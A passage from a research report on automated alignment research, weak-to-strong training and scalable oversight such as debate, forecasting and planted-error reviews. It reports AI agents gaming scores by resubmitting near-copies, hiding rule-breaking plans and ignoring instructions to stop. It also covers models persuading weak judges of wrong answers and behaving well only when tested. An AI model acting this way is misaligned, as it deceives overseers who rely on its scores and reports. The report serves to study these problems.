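2. For each pair, note how confident the teacher was, how steady the student's leaning was, and whether the two agreed.
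3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of that kind.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's leaning to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, use the trained student to improve the estimates, and repeat.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply B and is right 60 per cent of the time on similar pairs, while the student's leaning gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better. The odds of A to B are

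(0.7 × 0.4) : (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 : 0.18,

so A has a 61 per cent chance, and the method overrules the teacher. If the student's leaning gives A only a 52 per cent chance, the combined figure is 42 per cent and the method still favours the teacher's label, even if it is wrong.

This seems to be roughly what went wrong with Sonnet 4. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect this was because they had the model answer with a single letter. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger leanings, but they had not tried that.

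Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the best method's 0.97. The failure therefore shows little about how the best method would do on a production model.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten known alignment failures to reduce. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed, and how much larger the model was when Chen and colleagues later repeated the method.

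| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% | 1.8× |
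| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
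| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% | 2× |

The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall result is zero, so a method can't win by doing well on just one of them.

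Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it. The system locked this text before any results came in, and another model checked that the code matched it. These rules prevent agents from making up explanations after seeing the results, but a method could still come out on top by chance, because each team typically tried well over a hundred.

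### Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks differed much more than others from what the agents had seen. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark used a new setting in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools. For power seeking, it used new games from the same collection as the visible benchmark, which is closer to holding out a few related cases.

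Chen and colleagues also audited the methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the model while another AI rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is safer). They had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which method to audit, so the audit is a less biased test than the benchmarks. Behaviour improved for almost every type of failure and length of conversation, but by very different amounts. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks.

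For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The last part of the search may therefore have improved the benchmark scores without making the model more honest in new situations. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to be sure.

The selected methods still improved performance on the hidden benchmarks when used to train the larger models. This evidence is useful but limited, because the largest of these models had about 14 billion parameters and several came from the same family as the small one.

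Optimising for several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential for results to carry over to other benchmarks. When a team worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there, but only 2 per cent on a second benchmark and −12 per cent on a third, meaning the model got worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark improved their scores on it, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

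The methods also made the model worse at following instructions. This happened for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points in following instructions. A later version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability and drops the word "reliably" from the title.

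### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the participants had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The size of the agents' lead over human ideas depends on whether one compares averages or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20 per cent on average. The best human idea that passed the capability check closed 51 per cent, and one that failed it closed 68 per cent. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. That fits a comparison of 82 with 68, so Anthropic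 seems to have included the idea that failed the check.

The researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. The researchers handed in a written method and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' score is the best of about 150, which makes it too high on average. The comparison also used the benchmarks that the agents had been optimising instead of the hidden ones.

On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to beat a human idea that closed only 10 per cent of the gap, and they eventually closed 67 per cent. Because their early methods were no better than that idea, repeated feedback probably explains much of their lead. The post *takes on automating alignment* similarly argues that people could have beaten the agents in the April study if they had run as many experiments.

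For a developer who only wants a working method, this may not matter much. Agents can run far more experiments, and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. Most of their methods refined published ones. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

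### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The plan to use each AI system to align the next requires a weaker model to work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The gap between the two models was small, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method.

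In about 60 hours, the automated researcher tested more than 50 datasets. The best had roughly 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison is generous to Sonnet 5. The score came from a Petri audit of the ten failures, the same kind of audit Sonnet 5 had used to choose its data, while Anthropic's production training also has to deal with many other problems, such as political bias. The result shows that a slightly weaker model can greatly improve a measured set of behaviours in a stronger one. A new audit not used in the search would show how much of the improvement carries over.

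### Attempts to game the score

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the August study, an AI monitor found such attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of them, the agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few it disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The April study gives no comparable rate, but its agents found several shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted.

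The true rate in August could be higher, because the monitor counted only what it detected. The monitor also relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic warns may reveal less in future models.

An agent can also raise its score in an unwanted way without breaking any rule. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The top submission scored 48 on the safety measure, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed the refusal check scored 22. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and measured refusals from the start; otherwise, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful.

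### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No outside group appears to have replicated either study, although Anthropic has published the code. The closest independent evidence comes from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact. Its post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

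In the first project, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But questioning the agents partway through revealed that one had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method to exploit random variation in the score. In the third project, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that an AI judge would grade. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents were mostly resubmitting it in the hope of a luckier grade. They started doing this again even after the researchers told them to stop.

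The second project, which went best, was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The first methods immediately got the highest possible score, so the score was useless for finding better ones. The agents then invented harder tests and used them to find better methods. Arcadia's team suggests that the agents did what the researchers wanted because they had no score left to improve. This is only one example, but it conflicts with the idea that agents work well only when they have a number to improve.

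When Arcadia's team repeated the second and third projects, the new agents adopted much the same strategies, even though the repeat of the third used a different Claude model. Repeated runs can therefore share the same mistake, as with Eulig's agents.

### Why the two production tests turned out differently

Anthropic's two tests on production models tested different things, so the rise from no clear gain in April to 65 per cent of the gap in August may not reflect rapid progress. In April, Wen and colleagues took a finished method from a small model and applied it to Sonnet 4. In August, Sonnet 5 worked directly on the early version of Opus 4.8 and could see how that model responded to each set of data, so no method had to carry over from a small model to a large one.

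The August methods did carry over to the larger open models, a test closer to the one that failed in April. One likely reason is that the agents in August had to improve several benchmarks at once, while those in April worked on a single chat dataset. The April method also depended on the student's leanings before training, a signal that was too weak in Sonnet 4. Teaching a model to resist pressure from users may depend less on such details. However, the larger models in August were at most 4.7 times the size of the originals, so it is still unknown whether these methods would work on a production model without a new search.

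Searching directly on the new model is a practical way around this problem if someone can measure what needs to improve. The April study had correct labels for every test example, and the August study had benchmarks. People supervising an AI on questions beyond their own ability would have no correct labels to calculate a PGR from. Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge such work. The second April method is a warning, because it did well on mathematics but harmed performance on code, and researchers could tell only because they had the correct labels.

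### Missing benchmarks, further training and concealment

Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or because earlier models were too weak to show them, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast each new generation's failures from those of earlier generations. Such forecasts could be checked against past generations, but a new kind of failure would still be hard to predict. Chen and colleagues also accept that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

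Neither study tested whether the improvements last through further training. Developers often later train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as writing software. If cheating sometimes earns the reward, the new training could undo part of the earlier alignment training. Researchers could test for this fairly easily by training an improved model on other tasks and repeating the audit.

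A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be much harder to test. The small open models in these studies probably could not do this consistently. For Opus 4.8 and the larger open models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This guards against making the problem worse, but a model that already hid its behaviour from the audit could still pass. The agents would then be searching for training data that improved a score the model could control.

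## Supervising research that cannot be tested directly

The agents in both Anthropic studies were trying to raise scores, but nobody can calculate such a score for an overall safety assessment. One proposal for work that can't be scored is to train AI on related tasks that people can grade. Another is scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. Researchers also want to test judges on problems whose answers only the tester knows.

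### Gradable substitutes

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work people want done, from the training proxy, which is a gradable substitute for it. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The training proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since a model that does this well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

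For this to work, skill at the proxy must carry over to the true task, and from training to real use, where the cases are different. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to real use, because developers can keep training a model while people use it. But developers can only train it on tasks they can grade, so the extra training doesn't help skill at the proxy carry over to the true task. If the existing honesty tests are flawed, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design experiments with the same flaws.

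### From easy problems to hard ones

To study the step from proxy to true task, researchers train models on easy problems and test them on hard ones with known answers. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They used the answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of each question in six standard datasets. In their statistical model, a language model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

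1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. They split each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. On a test of general knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range upwards. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes left a model worse than it had been before.

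Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure difficulty. Several earlier studies used human measures such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found little relation between these measures and how hard questions are for models. If people judge which questions are hard, many of those questions may be easy for a model, which makes transfer look better than it is. People choosing training proxies for alignment research could make the same mistake.

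The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 small problems about networks of points and links. Plain supervised fine-tuning didn't help with larger problems, but every other method did. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew, and skills transferred less well to the same kind of problem written in a different form.

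In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with an automatic checker improved open-ended answers only up to a point. Further improvement required a reward model, a model that scores other models' answers. Training on checkable problems therefore doesn't remove the need for a good way to judge open-ended work, and a reward model trained on human ratings can reproduce the raters' mistakes.

Some methods try to avoid relying on human judgement by drawing out what a model already knows. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, with results similar to those from human supervision. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make such methods look too good. They built harder datasets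 to test both label-free methods and training on easy examples. One dataset labelled political statements for both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Other datasets contained almost no examples of malicious code, or mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well, and combining methods helped only partly. The models were small by current standards, but all of these difficulties also arise in alignment research.

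### Whether honest work carries over

A model may already be able to do the hard work, in which case training only has to make it use that ability. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers could train a model on instructions whose results they can check, such as writing a shopping list for a healthy meal, and hope that it learns to follow instructions in general, including an instruction to make progress in AI safety.

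Clymer and colleagues tested this on reward models that pick the better of two answers. A model trained on easy visual puzzles was right 75 per cent of the time on much harder ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another model, trained to judge Python programs, was right 84 per cent of the time on questions about US history. But on 6 of the 15 hardest changes of task, even the better methods did about as well as guessing, or worse.

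The reward models seemed to have learned to prefer text that resembles what people write on the internet. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks, even though using capitals would earn $100. They often failed on examples like this. In ordinary training examples, following the instruction and writing like a typical person lead to the same answer, so those examples can't show which of the two a model has learned.

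These reward models date from 2023. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides more recent evidence from agents that could do better at a task by exceeding their permissions. Agents trained only to succeed broke the rules more often, including in new scenarios. Agents that also had safety training broke them less often, even when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. These results support the idea that good conduct can carry over to new situations, though bad conduct did too. The researchers could also detect every violation they counted, which people could not do with hard-to-supervise research.

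Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels. Engineers can rely on wind tunnels because physics relates the forces on a small model to those on a full-sized aircraft. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI training. Before relying on a training proxy for a new kind of result, developers would need either such a theory or evidence that the proxy had predicted success on many true tasks whose answers were later found. Even with that evidence, they would be extrapolating from tasks that people could eventually grade. Bowkis and colleagues see scalable oversight as a way to reduce this extrapolation, because it might let people evaluate the true task directly.

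### How debate works

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which an AI has written a large change to a program:

1. The first AI claims that the change works.
2. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
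3. The first AI goes through the function's steps and cites the documentation of a software library it uses.
4. The second AI replies that the documentation describes a different version of the library.
5. The judge checks which version is installed and decides who wins.

The judge settles the dispute by checking one small fact, without having to understand the whole program. Developers can then use the verdicts to train both systems, in the hope that telling the truth becomes the best strategy because an opponent can expose any lie.

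### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can get away with a lie if the opponent can't find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which could take too long for any computer. If the opponent guesses a range, the debater divides that range into ten more. After three guesses, the opponent has only a one in 1,000 chance of having picked the false claim every time.

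Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover was right about the direction.

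In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and add that exactly one of them is false, so it can confidently reject the overall claim. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't find a probability that is far off and earns very little.

The cost is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is stable, which means that

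chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, because each step can have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong while the whole argument is certain to fail. The average reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only one in 100 million for ρ = 100, far too small to be useful in training.

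The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem still assumes that people judge the final simple claims correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for alignment research, where a final claim might be about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different system.

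### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who were not experts in the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. The debate result is encouraging, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, so 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups that voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, reached 65.3 per cent.

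Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Discussing the debate did not make panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies significantly more accurate. Outnumbered copies gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when it was wrong, and discussion made panels of seven more accurate.

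*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. The explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairs, but developers could check both conditions before using debate.

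A judge is harder to rely on when its verdicts are used for training, because the AI learns which arguments the judge accepts. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker one. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell as the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability is probably more important than the higher peak, since developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because in early runs without a limit the critic learned to win almost every time by writing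 more.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another form of scalable oversight, in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

Before relying on debate for a new kind of result, developers would need to know that the true side usually wins when the debaters are much more capable than the judge and the question requires judgement. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which the success of every oversight method tested fell as the capability gap grew. Experiments can measure this trend only for gaps that exist today, so applying it to a more capable system requires extrapolation. A theorem such as Brown-Cohen's reduces the extrapolation needed, but people still have to judge whether its assumptions hold for the new system.

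### Ten correct probabilities without an answer

A safety assessment also has to combine its findings into an overall probability. Suppose ten findings must all be right, and judges correctly give each a 90 per cent chance. The chance that all ten are right is 35 per cent if the findings are independent, and 90 per cent if they are either all right or all wrong. It is zero if exactly one must be wrong, as with the ten ranges of factors. So even when judges assess every finding correctly, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, depending on how the findings are related.

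Ten findings can be right or wrong in 1,024 combinations, and calculating the answer generally requires knowing how likely the different combinations are. The estimator in Brown-Cohen's method has to represent all of them, which is manageable only for a few claims at a time because the limit on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra claim. The method's claims are also either true or false, and a fixed rule combines them. In a safety assessment, however, the answers to the smaller questions are probabilities, and nobody can look up how those probabilities depend on each other. Debaters might not notice a shared assumption like the one behind the ten studies discussed earlier.

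Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on forecasts of related events whose outcomes are known. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, then scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but the score measures agreement with the original research, so a mistake shared by all of that research could go unnoticed.

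### Replaying finished research

Testing these methods requires problems that are hard to judge but have known answers. One source is research completed after a model's training cutoff, as in the replay tests discussed earlier.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system that predicted which of two research ideas would work better. The system was right for 64.4 per cent of 45 pairs, compared with 48.9 per cent for the majority vote of five experts. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be between about 50 and 77 per cent. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well experts and models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Experts were right about 20 per cent of the time and some models did slightly better, but the experts were good at knowing when to trust their predictions.

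In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people scored 73 per cent on yes-or-no questions about advances in AI, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 52.5 per cent. However, the advances had already happened, and the test relied on participants to skip any they recognised. *TasteVal* (2026) reports that newer models are better at predicting the scores of machine-learning experiments. Models have closed half the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible accuracy, and if the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

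Other tests have an agent do research instead of predicting its results. *ARE-bench* (2026) places agents at 75 points in real research projects, with the outdated files and failed attempts still in place. *Into the Unknown* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers graded agents' attempts at the same work. Using unpublished work largely avoids the risk that the answer was in the training data.

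A replay would have to show that an AI reaches sound conclusions on the kind of question people want it to answer. But testers can replay only questions that research has settled, and these are mostly questions that experiments could answer. Success would be good evidence that the AI can handle other questions of that sort. Trusting it on a question that nobody can settle, such as whether a much more capable system has hidden goals, would mean extrapolating from those results.

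### Non-experts judging what experts know

A tester can also use questions that experts can answer and the judges can't. If a form of AI help lets non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also let experts judge work beyond their own ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a test in which non-experts checked GPT-4's answers to questions on subjects such as the invented language Lojban. Some of them also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Experts had confirmed that 75 per cent of the answers were right, so any form of help has to raise the judges' scores above the 75 per cent they would get by accepting every answer.

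The experiment by Carro and colleagues is also relevant here, but its result of 57.6 per cent is far from expert judgement. Before relying on such help, developers would want non-experts to come close to expert accuracy across many subjects, and to keep doing so as the subjects became harder. Relying on it for work that no expert can judge would still be extrapolation. Experts have the knowledge that non-experts lack, but they may share a false belief that nobody has noticed, and their answer key would contain it too.

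### Planting errors for reviewers to find

When testers plant errors in research papers, they know what a reviewer should find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best system caught 71.6 per cent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers on 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest reviewers caught 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught less than 5 per cent even of the blatant ones.

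Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 errors, but seven escaped them all. If the systems had missed errors independently, and all errors had been equally hard to find, there would have been less than a 2 per cent chance of even one escaping. Using several reviewers may therefore help less than the total of 93 suggests. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a paper needed, such as a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. The most serious flaw in a safety assessment could also be an omission, such as a test that nobody thought to run.

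Detection rates can help to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch a share r of all errors and have found n, the number still hidden is about

n × (1 − r) / r.

If reviewers catch 71 per cent of errors (r) and find ten real ones, about four remain. But if training has already removed the kinds of error that reviewers notice, they might catch only 20 per cent of those left, and finding ten would mean that about 40 remain. Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

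Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch many planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a way to measure both detection and false alarms. It planted 90 mistakes to see how many an AI checker would catch, and had people judge whether 316 problems the checker reported in published papers were real.

Before relying on a reviewer for a new kind of research, developers would need to know how often it catches the errors that such research actually contains. They can measure this only for known errors, so applying the result to unknown errors is again extrapolation. Although it would still leave out undiscovered errors, a test would be more realistic if it used real mistakes that people found after publication. For example, a tester could give reviewers the first version of the prover–estimator paper, provided the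 correction wasn't in their training data.
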